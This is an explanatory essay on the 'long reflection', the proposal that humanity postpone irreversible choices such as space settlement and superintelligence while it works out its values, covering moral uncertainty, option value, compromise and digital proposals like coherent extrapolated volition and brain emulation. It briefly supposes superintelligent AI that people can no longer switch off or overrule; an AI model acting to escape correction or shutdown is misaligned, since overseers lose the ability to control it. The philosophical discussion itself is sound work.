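# The long reflection and how to keep the world safe while it lasts

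## What the long reflection is and what it would forbid

The long reflection is a proposal that humanity should spend centuries or longer working out what is worth doing before taking steps it cannot undo. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord gave the idea its present form between 2018 and 2020. Much of the debate has taken place within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find out how to do the most good with their money and time.

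Most mistakes can be corrected. A government can repeal a bad tax, and a country can close a power station it regrets having built. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that humanity had done well by trial and error, in which people work out why something went wrong and the failure itself gives them the will to change. A few choices can't be corrected this way. Once settlers have left for other star systems, nobody can call them back, and the values they set out with will shape whatever they build. Once somebody has built superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, people may no longer be able to switch it off or overrule it. During the long reflection, people would postpone choices like these until they had a much better idea of what they would be choosing.

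### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Existential risk is the chance of such an event. The loss must be permanent, so a plague that killed half the world's people wouldn't count if the survivors could rebuild. Ord gave Fitch two examples in which people survive. In one, a collapse ruins the environment so thoroughly that humans live as foragers forever. In the other, which he calls a "world in chains", a totalitarian regime takes over the planet and nobody ever escapes its rule.

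The world in chains is also an example of lock-in, in which people can no longer in practice change a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) describes every existential catastrophe as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Lock-in can also happen without a tyrant. In a passage collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagines a society whose obedient AI systems already run the economy, and whose members tell the machines to find out what is right and do it. Although MacAskill is sympathetic to the view that there are moral truths to discover, he thought this would be "quite a reckless thing to do". If the machines got ethics wrong, there might be nobody left who could correct them.

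Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. A civilisation that stays at home for a thousand years can still leave afterwards, but it loses that choice if it leaves at once, and it loses every choice if it goes extinct. But the value of keeping a choice open depends on who eventually makes it. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, thinks people give option value too much weight, because in most of the futures with a great deal of suffering, careful and compassionate people never get to decide anything.

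Existential security is Ord's name for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Keeping it low is the harder part. An EA Forum post, *What is existential security*, repeats an example from Ord's book that at a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would last only another hundred centuries on average. Ord compares the work to dealing with fire, where people have to put out the one now burning and also make sure that fire never seriously threatens them again.

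### How the idea developed

MacAskill described the long reflection in a January 2018 podcast interview, which Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. He arrived at the idea partly by considering how people with different values could cooperate. They want different futures, so they can't easily work together to build the best one, but there may be a halfway point they would all be glad to reach. He suggested a world in which the risk of extinction is close to zero and people spend a very long time arguing about what matters, without settling the stars or building civilisation to any one design.

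He wanted "as little locked in as possible", which ruled out committing even to one method of doing ethics. He thought people could safely commit to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as more intelligence, better knowledge of the world, more empathy and more cooperation. If some disagreements never went away, he said, the universe is big enough for people to compromise, with one part of civilisation devoted to art and flourishing in the ordinary sense and other parts to pure bliss.

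In September 2018 MacAskill discussed the subject again with Lucas Perry in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, this time starting from AI. People who talk about "aligning" AI tend to conflate several problems. Getting a machine to tidy a room without putting the cat in the bin is, MacAskill said, broadly a technical problem. Getting machines to serve the preferences of a whole society is harder, because somebody has to decide how to combine those preferences. Working out what anybody ought to do is a different problem again, and no survey of preferences will settle it. A few hundred years ago, he observed, "what do we want?" would have meant what white men wanted.

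His advice on what we ought to do was to "punt it". Humanity should reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, build a society that can think well and keep its options open, and then take as long as it needs. AI systems could do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new experiences for people to learn from. Humans would do the judging, or hand it over only very gradually.

In February 2019 the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, announced a new programme of work in *Introducing GPI's new research agenda* (2019). In the agenda, the institute treated it as an open question for philosophers and economists whether a long reflection would be warranted before an irreversible decision of immense importance, such as spreading to the stars, and if so, how humanity should carry it out.

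Ord gave a firmer answer in *The Precipice* (March 2020), where he made the long reflection the middle phase of a three-phase strategy for humanity. People first reach existential security, then reflect on what to do with the future they have secured, and only then set about achieving humanity's potential. The order follows from Ord's diagnosis that human power has outgrown human wisdom. Security comes first because a catastrophe could cut the reflection short at any time, and reflection comes next because even a safe and powerful civilisation could commit its future to a mistake.

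Ord gave Fitch examples of the questions people would consider. If people can leave the Earth, how should they govern a growing number of planets? If they can alter their bodies and basic ways of being, should all humans keep certain qualities in common, or should they diverge over millions of years? Do they want one unified future or many different ones, and would the many need some kind of constitution to prevent war between them? He pictured a public conversation about these questions that anyone could join and that people with other projects could ignore.

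### How long it would take

The proposed lengths range from centuries to millions of years. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry lists four: "centuries (or more)" from Ord's book, "perhaps tens of thousands of years" from the Global Priorities Institute, "thousands or millions of years" from a 2019 essay by the AI and philosophy writer Wei Dai, and a million years from MacAskill's conversation with Perry.

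MacAskill argues that the reflection can be long because it would still take up only a small part of humanity's future, which may last billions of years. In January 2018 he suggested ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and compared humanity to someone choosing a career, who ought to give the matter at least a few minutes' thought. The comparison is loose, since 10,000 years out of a billion is the same share as about seven hours out of an eighty-year life. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested at least 0.1% of the whole time, which is a million years for a billion-year future. MacAskill gave Perry the same figure eight months later, by then measuring against the half a billion to a billion years that the Earth has left and the hundred trillion or so before the stars burn out. The institute's agenda cited MacAskill for the idea and added no separate argument for its own figure.

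If this reasoning works, it shows that humanity could delay for a long time without losing much, but not that the reflection needs that long. Someone with eighty years to live could reasonably spend a month choosing a career, but would have no reason to continue if the answer were clear after a week.

Ord told Fitch that the long reflection "could last for centuries", mainly to make the point that a secure humanity would have no need to rush. By 2026 he was saying that it should ideally take thousands of years, because humanity has made dramatic moral progress over about three thousand years, often when only a few scattered people had the freedom to think about such things. He thinks that if we remove the traps where the process could get stuck and give it long enough, it should succeed. Billions of educated people in constant contact may move faster than a few scattered scholars, but nobody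 knows how much of the work is left, and all of these figures are better read as rough orders of magnitude than as estimates. Ord puts the upper limit at millions of years, when waiting would start to lose an appreciable part of the future.

### What would stop and what would carry on

Ord's 2026 remarks come from the online comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026), which on 24 July proposed a long process of repairing human flaws as an alternative to one that seems to be mostly about thinking. Dai tagged Ord and MacAskill in the comments, and Ord joined in. (Dai addresses him there as "Toby" and asks about "your book".) His replies settle several points that *The Precipice* had left vague.

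The long reflection would delay "radical technologies and choices", and Ord's two examples are superintelligence and a spread of humanity through the galaxy. Even these would not have to wait until everybody had finished reflecting. People would hold back a technology that might pose an existential risk until they were sure the risk was low, had found a low-risk version, or had established that the risk was unavoidable. They could then adopt it if they judged it worth having. The economist Robin Hanson has attacked the long reflection as a ban on nearly all change, which Ord calls a straw man.

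Many activities would therefore continue. Scientific research would go on, since Ord counts learning what is physically achievable, and what it would require, as part of the reflection itself. MacAskill expected people to deal with poverty and other pressing problems during this period. Ord would also have people build many "narrower and safer tools" to help with the thinking, such as Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics program Mathematica. He didn't say how he would classify the general-purpose AI models of 2026, which are neither narrow nor superintelligent.

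Human enhancement is another awkward case. MacAskill listed higher intelligence and greater empathy among the things that are good on any view, and the Global Priorities Institute allowed for "improved cognitive ability" during the reflection. But Ord wants the reflection to answer, among other questions, whether people should change their basic ways of being. A society that re-engineered its members' minds to think better would have answered part of that question in advance.

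Ord also wants the process to have no formal structure. Philosophy made its progress over three thousand years without one, and he worries that an official procedure could itself become a trap. This view is much less plausible for the restraint than for the thinking, because somebody has to decide whether a given technology counts as radical, and somebody has to stop the country or company that wants to build it anyway.

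Dai also doubted the order of Ord's phases. He thought people could secure the world only once they had largely finished correcting themselves, because a flawed humanity might corrupt its own deliberation or end it early out of overconfidence. Ord replied that it still makes sense to deal with current dangers and build good defences against future ones before starting to reflect. He expects the remaining traps to move slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. But he granted that "eliminate all traps, then reflect" is a simplification, so some of the danger would remain during the reflection.

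### Before superintelligence or after it

Dai asked Ord whether the long reflection was supposed to happen before or after superintelligence. Ord said before, and added that he thought MacAskill had meant the same. His reason was that humanity does not have to take the risk of reaching superintelligence at all.

He may be wrong about MacAskill. In the January 2018 interview, the reflection begins at a point of "far greater technological power than we have now", with "vast intelligence" available, which could mean cleverer humans with better tools. The September interview is harder to read that way. Perry said that we would first solve the control of AI on the way to human-level and perhaps superintelligent systems, and that the long reflection would come afterwards. MacAskill went along with this, saying "then comes the million years of philosophy". The AI systems he describes, which run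 the economy and do moral philosophy under human judgement, are part of the same sequence.

The long reflection has therefore come in two versions, and an argument against one may not apply to the other. If the reflection comes after superintelligence, people have already taken one of the most dangerous steps, and their AI thinks so fast that it is hard to see why the work should take thousands of years. If it comes before, humanity avoids that step for as long as it holds back, but it has to do most of the thinking itself. It also has to prevent, for longer than any state has lasted, the building of a technology that many people want.

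That second undertaking, in which living people pass the work from one generation to the next, needs three things. The process has to improve people's judgement, since a thousand years of the same quarrels would leave them no better able to choose than they are today. The world has to survive nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and whatever else people invent in the meantime. And the delay has to be worth what people would lose by it, starting with those who live and die while it lasts.

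## The case for waiting: moral error and irreversible choices

MacAskill and Ord have one main argument for putting off the largest decisions. It has four premises:

1. Past societies were confident in their moral views and badly wrong.
2. We are probably badly wrong about something too.
3. Some of the choices ahead of us are permanent and vast.
4. More thought would improve those choices.

If all four are true, humanity has a good reason to think for longer before it chooses. That reason may still not be enough, because waiting has drawbacks and the people who choose later may not be the ones who did the thinking.

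### Whether we are probably wrong

In an interview that MichaelA excerpts, MacAskill uses Aristotle as an example of a confident mistake. Aristotle was clever, morally serious and ahead of his time on many issues, but he still defended slavery because he thought some people couldn't have good lives without it. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) makes the same point about whole societies. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, while they still crucified people and owned slaves. They didn't see how much further they had to go, and Williams thinks we are in the same position. He expects that the first generation to get everything right will have had parents who got nearly everything right. His own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. If today's values are the right ones, his generation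 is the first to find them obvious, which would be remarkable luck.

Williams admits that he is not a historian and that his picture of sincere wrongdoers is mostly an impression. In July 2026, Ord gave Wiblin an example from more recent history. Between about 1880 and 1920, he said, every intellectual group was discussing eugenics, and people generally assumed that everyone would practise it once they knew how. Their descendants learned how but no longer wanted to do it. The people who discussed eugenics were educated and lived in societies much like ours, and they might well have used the technology if it had been available in 1910.

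One could object that we are judging the past by our own standards. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), point out that modern people are products of the history that produced modern values, so that history looks to them like progress. This is a good reason to doubt that values have improved, but it gives no society a reason to be confident in its own values. The Romans and we disagree about slavery, so at least one of us is badly wrong. The argument requires only a long record of societies that confidently disagreed and some fact for them to disagree about.

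Williams also has an argument that doesn't depend on history. Someone might be 95% confident that each of fifteen practices is not a moral catastrophe, including legal abortion, the American rate of imprisonment and the neglect of the world's poor. If these judgments are independent, the chance that all fifteen are right is 0.95^15, or about 46%. So this person should think it more likely than not that at least one of the practices is a moral catastrophe.

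Playing safe doesn't help much, because on many issues either choice could be a terrible mistake. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States allows about a million murders a year. If they have no moral standing, about a million women a year who become pregnant by accident and raise the child may be taking on a life-changing burden because of a false belief.

The 5% figure for each mistake is only an illustration, and the total depends heavily on how the mistakes are related. If no more than one of them could be real, the chance of at least one rises from 54% to 75%, which is one reason Williams gives for calling his own calculation conservative. If either all fifteen are real or none are, the chance is only 5%. Someone who thinks ordinary moral opinion is broadly reliable has a reason to doubt all fifteen at once, and should put the chance closer to 5%. But even a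 5% chance of a wrong on the scale of slavery is a large risk to make permanent.

### Choices that nobody could reverse

People have tried before to stop later generations from undoing their choices. Williams gives the example of the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 in the hope of keeping the southern states from seceding. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the subject, but it was never ratified. Williams thinks that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might have been wrong.

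The people who wanted lock-in in 1861 could use only written documents to achieve it. MacAskill thinks that people will have much better tools this century, as Brobin (2026) reports in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*. Rulers now die and their successors change things, but a future ruler might live indefinitely, write the regime's values into AI systems that nobody can overthrow, or design citizens who already hold those values. If a star system is easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it first might keep it forever. All of this is conjecture, as nobody has yet made a regime permanent or knows whether defenders would have the advantage in a war between stars.

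The blog post *For A Deep Reflection* warns that settling space could make moral errors permanent. If people had left for the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have carried slavery across the galaxy. Sixty years ago they would have taken segregation, and today they might take factory farming. Some colonies would presumably have reformed themselves later, but nobody on Earth could have forced the others to.

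### Whether more thought would help

The premise that more thought would improve the choices is the weakest of the four, and some of the best reasons to doubt it come from people who favour reflection. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask what caused the moral changes that most readers count as progress. The cause may have been a single wave of liberal values that happened to start where the industrial revolution did, or it may have been pressure to conform. For example, the Mormon Church gave up plural marriage in 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but not because anyone persuaded them with better arguments.

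Moorhouse and MacAskill also observe that oppressed groups won many of their rights by protesting, striking and organising. Chickens, of which humans kill some 200 million a day, can't do any of those things, and neither can people who don't exist yet. If moral progress has depended on victims who could speak up, a thousand years of thought may do little for those who can't. Many of the biggest questions about the far future concern such beings.

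*For A Deep Reflection* argues that anyone who denies that more reflection would improve our decisions should want less of it, since it would be an odd coincidence if we were already doing exactly the right amount. This argument fails because extra reflection might make no difference, as when someone who has read dozens of reviews of a washing machine reads one more. A reader of the post objected that every step of reasoning may contain an error, so a long chain of steps that nobody tests in practice will probably end in a mistake. The reader would rather have people reflect and expand at the same time. That is good advice for experiments that people can abandon, such as a new kind of school or town, but not for an irreversible step such as settling another star system.

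More thought can also lead people away from the truth. In the interview *Toby Ord on the perils of maximising the good that you do*, Ord says that the theories furthest from current belief are the least likely to contain the prejudices of the day, which gives them "reformative power". They also carry a greater risk of recommending things that are wrong. Extra time reduces this danger only if people use it to check their more surprising conclusions before acting on them, and they may not reason well enough to do that. Still, unreliable thought can be useful if it improves the odds of being right by enough to change what people choose.

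### What waiting is worth

That condition can be put as a sum:

Value of waiting = value expected when choosing after learning − value expected when choosing now

Suppose two moral theories, A and B, are equally likely to be true, and humanity can build one of three futures. The scores are invented.

| Future | Score if A is true | Score if B is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's ideal | 100 | 0 | 50 |
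| B's ideal | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| A compromise | 90 | 90 | 90 |

If we ignore the compromise, choosing now means guessing at one ideal, for an average of 50. If people could first find out which theory is true, they would get 100, so waiting would gain them 50. If reflection leads them to the true theory only three times in four, they get 75 on average, and waiting gains them 25. If reflection does no better than a coin toss, waiting gains them nothing.

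With the compromise available, people can have 90 today, and even perfect knowledge adds only 10. Moderately good thinking adds nothing. Someone who has become 75% sure of A can expect 75 from A's ideal and 90 from the compromise, so they choose the compromise, as they would have before thinking. Thinking would change their choice only if it made them more than 90% sure of one theory.

The gain from waiting would also vanish if the same future were best on both theories, or if the delay were dangerous enough. If the compromise were not available, a 50% chance of losing everything during the wait would cancel the whole benefit of perfect knowledge.

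The calculation makes two assumptions that people might reject. It treats 100 points on one theory as worth the same as 100 on the other, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can compare theories like that. It also assumes that whoever chooses later will, like the person waiting, want to act on the true theory. Learning more can lower the expected score if they want something else, but not if they share that aim and nothing is lost by waiting, because they can then ignore what they have learned.

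### How far moral theories can diverge

Real moral theories can disagree by more than 100 points. Population ethics, the study of how to value futures that contain different numbers of people, provides an example. The total view adds up everybody's welfare. A critical-level view first subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare, so a new life counts as an improvement only if its welfare is above that level. If a trillion people each have a welfare of 1, where 0 is a life barely worth living, they are worth plus one trillion on the total view. On a critical-level view with the level at 2, they are worth minus one trillion, because each person counts as minus 1.

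Suppose humanity could either create these people or stay at home, which adds nothing on either view. Someone who finds the two views equally likely has no reason to prefer either option today, because both have an expected value of zero. If people first settled the moral question of which view was true, they would create the trillion in one case and stay at home in the other, which would raise the expected value to half a trillion.

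But suppose the same resources could support 300 billion people with a welfare of 3. This population would be worth 900 billion on the total view and 300 billion on the critical-level view, so choosing it now would be worth 600 billion on average. Learning first would raise this only to 650 billion, so having this decent middle option reduces the value of waiting by nine tenths.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect such middle options to become harder to find as people become more powerful. Today, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfied preferences can both support better hospitals. Given enough technology, the first might want to create minds in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, while the second might see little value in such minds.

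Small mistakes could matter too. Brobin explains that if the value of a future is the product of ten factors, a civilisation that gets 90% of the way on each achieves only 35% of the possible value. If the factors add instead, it achieves 90%. Whether they add or multiply is an unsolved moral question.

Philosophers are also still inventing moral theories. In February 2026 MacAskill told Wiblin about his new "saturation view", on which each further copy of the same kind of life adds less value. The best future would therefore contain a great variety of lives, and a trillion nearly identical people would be worth much less than adding up their wellbeing suggests. A civilisation that had committed itself to a particular future a few years earlier would not have considered this possibility.

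### If careful people never agree

Williams addresses his paper mainly to moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that the case for reflection doesn't depend on realism. Anyone who wants to make the universe beautiful should plan carefully, whether or not they believe beauty is objective.

That is right for one person with one set of tastes, but less convincing for ten billion people. Suppose what is good, for each person, is whatever that person would want after careful reflection. Then everyone has a reason to do their own thinking, but much less reason to wait for everyone else's, which may reach conclusions they would hate. Without realism, a shared period of reflection looks more like a truce between people who want different things. A truce may be worth having, but people would keep it for different reasons.

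Moral realism doesn't guarantee agreement either. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the true moral view might strike most people as alien. Some would avoid learning it in case it obliged them to do something, and others would learn it and not care. If realism is false, they see little reason to expect people's views to converge. Even if two people became classical utilitarians, and so wanted the greatest total pleasure, they would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of brain or machine produces them most efficiently.

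In 2018 MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on the correct view, if there is one. He told Perry that if they didn't, he would become more suspicious of the idea that there is any fact of the matter. So even a reflection that ended in disagreement would teach people something about whether a correct view exists.

Felix Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, thinks this is the likely ending. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, a pluralist who held that there are many real goods and that some of them can't be had together. Stocker's main example is the conflict between Classical and Christian values. Both systems contain obvious goods, but in two thousand years nobody has built a state on the Classical ideal without systematically breaking Christian rules. Athens and Sparta couldn't be combined either, although both belonged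 to the Classical world. Stocker concludes that if there is no single best way to live, the long reflection has no great answer to find and is pointless.

Pluralism still leaves room for moral discovery. Athens and Sparta may both have had real virtues, but both kept slaves, and people can discover that slavery is wrong without ranking the two cities. Pluralism also makes lock-in worse, since a civilisation that permanently adopted Sparta's values would lose whatever was good about Athens. But it makes it harder to say when the reflection should end, because people who expect no final answer can't wait for one.

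If people never agree, MacAskill's answer is to divide the universe among them. He suggested to Perry that each of ten billion people might receive a ten-billionth of it, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and then trade. He worried that if moral questions have a correct answer, many owners might miss it. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a more lopsided deal that would give both sides almost everything they wanted. People with ordinary tastes would turn the Milky Way into their utopia, and total utilitarians would take every other galaxy within reach.

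Deals like this work when people want different things, but they work badly when two groups both want as much as possible of the same resources, such as worshippers of rival gods who each want every temple. Threats are another danger. If one person cares about animals and another doesn't, the second can threaten to mistreat animals unless the first makes concessions. A division of the galaxies would also be permanent, and its terms would depend on who had power at the time. So compromise makes it less important to find the one true theory, but people would still need to think hard before agreeing to a deal.

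### Who would hold the options later

Gloor's worry that careful and compassionate people may never get to use their options comes from *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018), which he wrote for people who care more about preventing terrible futures than about creating wonderful ones. They are often told to help humanity survive anyway, because if their moral view is right, wise descendants will discover this and either decide not to settle space or settle it very carefully.

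Gloor objects that if modest, compassionate and philosophically careful people are in charge, most of the bad futures have already been avoided. Keeping humanity alive would then preserve an option mainly for people who would have behaved well anyway. He still accepts that option value should raise the priority of preventing extinction "quite a bit", partly because our descendants may learn things that change how everyone sees the risks.

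The earlier sum assumed that whoever chooses later will want to act on the true theory, an assumption Gloor rejects. In the version without a compromise, choosing now is worth 50. Suppose that after the wait, careful people would produce a future worth 100 if they were in charge, and anyone else would produce one worth minus 100. Waiting then breaks even only if careful people have a three in four chance of ending up in charge.

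In the forum post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, Winston (2023) collects this and similar arguments, and asks why a world would be so dystopian if its inhabitants were able and willing to stop and think. The post also quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who find little option value even in good futures, since people decent enough not to settle space for moral reasons would probably settle it decently if they did. The population example is a reason to doubt this, because kind and careful people can still be wrong about which view is true. If they believed in the total view, they could create a trillion lives that, on the critical-level view, make things a trillion units worse.

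Some replies went further than the post. One commenter wrote that human-run futures could be terrible even after careful reflection, because many people value retribution or want to punish outsiders and heretics. If machines bent on turning the universe into paperclips first held a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue, nobody else would find this reassuring. The commenter thought that option value works best for people who will make the later choice themselves. Another commenter complained that the title might lead people to think Winston opposed keeping options open in general, when the post was criticizing one argument for preventing extinction.

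That complaint is fair. Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, observes that any effort to secure a long happy future also makes a long miserable one more likely, because it might make the future long without making it happy. This is a serious problem for anyone whose only plan is survival, but people who fear terrible futures still have a reason to support postponing the settlement of space. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Winston also quotes, warns that if people settle space before they have reflected together, the distances between their civilisations could make it much harder for them to cooperate on preventing suffering or any other moral priority. Gloor's objection therefore does little to weaken the case for waiting, though it does rule out leaving the hard moral questions to our descendants and trusting them to be wise.

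### What the argument supports

The argument supports at most a presumption against permanent steps, not a wait of any particular length. The presumption is strongest when the leading moral theories conflict sharply over a step, nobody can find a good compromise, further thought could realistically change the decision, and careful people will still be there to make it. It weakens with each condition that isn't met.

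The argument also affects who should decide. MacAskill told Wiblin in 2026 that any single actor probably has the wrong moral view, even after reflecting. He would rather aim for "viatopia", his term for a state of society from which people can steer towards something good, than for anyone's present idea of utopia. If he is right, a dictator who reflected alone for a thousand years before acting would technically follow the proposal but miss most of its benefit.

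Williams, whose paper makes the fullest case that we are in error, thinks we should look for the error now rather than wait. If our society is doing something as bad as slavery without knowing it, people are suffering now, and he thinks finding the mistake deserves sacrifices on the scale of a war, such as lower living standards to pay for science and education. He also wants laws that expire unless people choose to renew them, so that society can change quickly once it knows what to change. His view is compatible with a long delay before settling the stars, because people can put off a permanent choice while they search for mistakes as fast as they can. But if they could find such a mistake in a hundred years and took ten thousand, it would harm people for 9,900 years longer than it had to.

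## Living people or idealised digital versions of them

Computers might speed up the search for moral mistakes. Since at least 2004, AI researchers have proposed giving the hard questions to idealised digital versions of people. These would be emulations or computed models with more knowledge and more time to think than anyone alive has. The rest of humanity, or an AI acting for it, would then follow their conclusions.

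### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has followed his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would ask for if he knew better. He wants a superintelligent AI to work out the volition of all humanity and act on it.

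The AI would start from models of the minds of everyone alive, possibly including complete readouts of their brains, and whatever else it knows about the world. It would then predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together", influencing one another as they did. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes nobody should ever kill out of hatred, and that he hopes to become someone who hates no one. The person Fred hopes to become would be horrified by the plan, so the killing isn't part of Fred's volition.

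Next the AI looks for agreement. It weighs how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. Where it can't predict what people would decide, it leaves the choice open for them, and if their wishes are too chaotic to predict, it should shut down safely. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If our distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have. While still writing the paper, he began to doubt that such rules should be built in from the start, because a program that needs broad agreement to change anything might also need it to get rid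 of its own bad rules.

The AI carries out the result. But Yudkowsky meant the program only as a first step, mainly to find out what humanity would like to replace it with. That might be another AI, a constitution, or something nobody has thought of. He also expected people to become wise enough one day to govern by direct vote. Until then, the AI would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and his advice was to "take it sloooow". The result of a very fast calculation might therefore be that living people should have a long reflection.

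### Christiano's indirect normativity

"Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a method of finding the right values instead of a list of them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned the idea into a precise goal. A 2023 blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, explains the method in plain words:

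1. Make a mathematical model of one person's brain.
2. Describe an imaginary environment in which that brain could spend centuries thinking about what is good.
3. Let U be the measure of value that the person finally settles on.
4. Give the AI the goal of making the world score as highly as possible on U.

The AI could estimate U without anyone running the simulation. The blogger compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), a definite number that mathematicians can estimate even though no one can count that far. The AI would similarly estimate U from what it knew about the person and about moral argument. It could act sensibly long before it had a good estimate. The philosopher in the model probably won't conclude that everyone should die next week, so the AI has a reason to keep people alive and leave the big choices open while it improves its estimate.

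Christiano said this was the first precise goal he knew of "which does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI. His *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a program that consults a person on about 1% of questions, chosen at random, and answers the rest by predicting what the person would say. He later moved towards a scheme that relies on living people. An AI would protect them while they thought things over in their own way, and would then do what they decided. He expected this to be safer and easier to build than an AI that obeys an idealised digital version of a person.

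### Emulated people at high speed

A whole-brain emulation is a software copy of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Engineers might scan the brains of a thousand volunteers, run the copies in a virtual world with a good library, and let them argue. The computer would carry out their thinking instead of predicting where it would lead. The emulations would report their conclusions to the people outside, who might have promised to follow them or kept the right to refuse.

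The attraction is speed:

Calendar time = years of thought ÷ speed relative to a human brain

Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed could do 10,000 years of thinking in ten calendar years. If the annual risk of extinction were one in a thousand, humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving those ten years, but about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000. Most of the people who started the project would live to hear the answer. No institution would have to last four hundred generations, and if the emulations discovered some great wrong, people could stop it thousands of years sooner.

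This is a strong case, but the calculation leaves out a good deal, including questions that depend on events in the ordinary world. The emulations might want to know, for example, how a new kind of school turned out and how its pupils felt about it at forty. If just 1% of the work had to be done at ordinary speed, that part would take a hundred years and the whole project about 110. Making the emulations another thousand times faster would save only ten of those years.

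Some risks depend on how much time passes, and others on how much research is done. Fast computers don't make an asteroid more likely to hit the Earth this year, but a country that can emulate a thousand philosophers at high speed can also emulate weapons designers. Unless somebody prevents that, ten years of emulation could bring as many new dangers as centuries of ordinary research.

Nobody can build these emulations yet. In 2024 neuroscientists published a map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. The map shows which cells connect, but it doesn't capture everything the fly had learned or how experience would change its brain. Researchers have used it to simulate some of what a fly's brain does, such as its response to the taste of sugar. If learning to emulate a human mind takes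 another fifty years, the ten-year project will take sixty, and humanity will have to survive that long. AI might speed up the neuroscience, but an AI that could do so might be one of the technologies that people wanted to postpone.

### Whether the copies would get it right

Any workable model of a brain leaves something out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Hungry people are less generous and think less clearly, so an engineer might decide to leave hunger out of the model. But someone who could never go hungry might also care less about people who do. The engineer would seem to be simplifying a program but would also be settling a moral question. This problem doesn't arise with living people, because they aren't copies.

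Yudkowsky thought the AI could work with imperfect models of people. It might be unable to say what a particular person would want and still be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree on something. Pollsters rely on the same principle, since individual errors tend to cancel out in a large sample. But an error that all the models share doesn't cancel out. If eight billion models all underestimate how much people care about their ancestors' traditions, the total will underestimate it too.

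Somebody also has to decide whose brain to copy and at what age, what surroundings to give the copy, and how long to run it. The blogger notes that people have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years, but nobody has strong intuitions about how long to simulate a philosopher. Yudkowsky avoids choosing one person by including everyone, but accepts that the programmers' starting definition might still affect where humanity ends up.

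Including everyone is also risky. If only 20% of people cared about fairness, the other 80% might allow anyone with a computer to create minds and torture them, or rewrite the program to ignore the 20%. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility". He still refused to write a list of rights into the program, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

A reflection among living people also depends on its starting point. If it had begun in 1900, eugenicists would have had a large part in it. The digital route has an advantage here, because people can run it many times, while living humanity gets only one try. They could start a hundred simulations with different philosophers, who read the same books in a different order. If ninety-five reached the same conclusion, it would at least not be an accident of the order of the reading. If they split into five camps, people would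 know not to put much trust in any camp's conclusion.

Nobody knows what ten thousand years of life would do to a mind. A society of emulations could come to follow a charismatic leader or slowly lose interest in people outside the simulation, and each change might feel like progress to its members. Living societies are open to the same value drift, but if the emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed, outsiders would have very little time to notice it. A government that checked on them once a month would let 83 years of their time pass between checks. A lone emulated philosopher would also have nobody to push back, and a thousand copies of that philosopher would share the same blind spots. In their February 2026 interview, MacAskill and Wiblin agreed that dictators reflect badly because nobody of equal standing pushes back against them.

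Mathematicians can deal with very fast thinkers because they don't have to trust them. AI systems now prove theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades, and a proof-checking program can confirm every step. Such a program could also help a little with ethics by confirming that, if the total view is true, a trillion barely happy people outweigh some smaller and happier population, but no program can check whether the total view is true.

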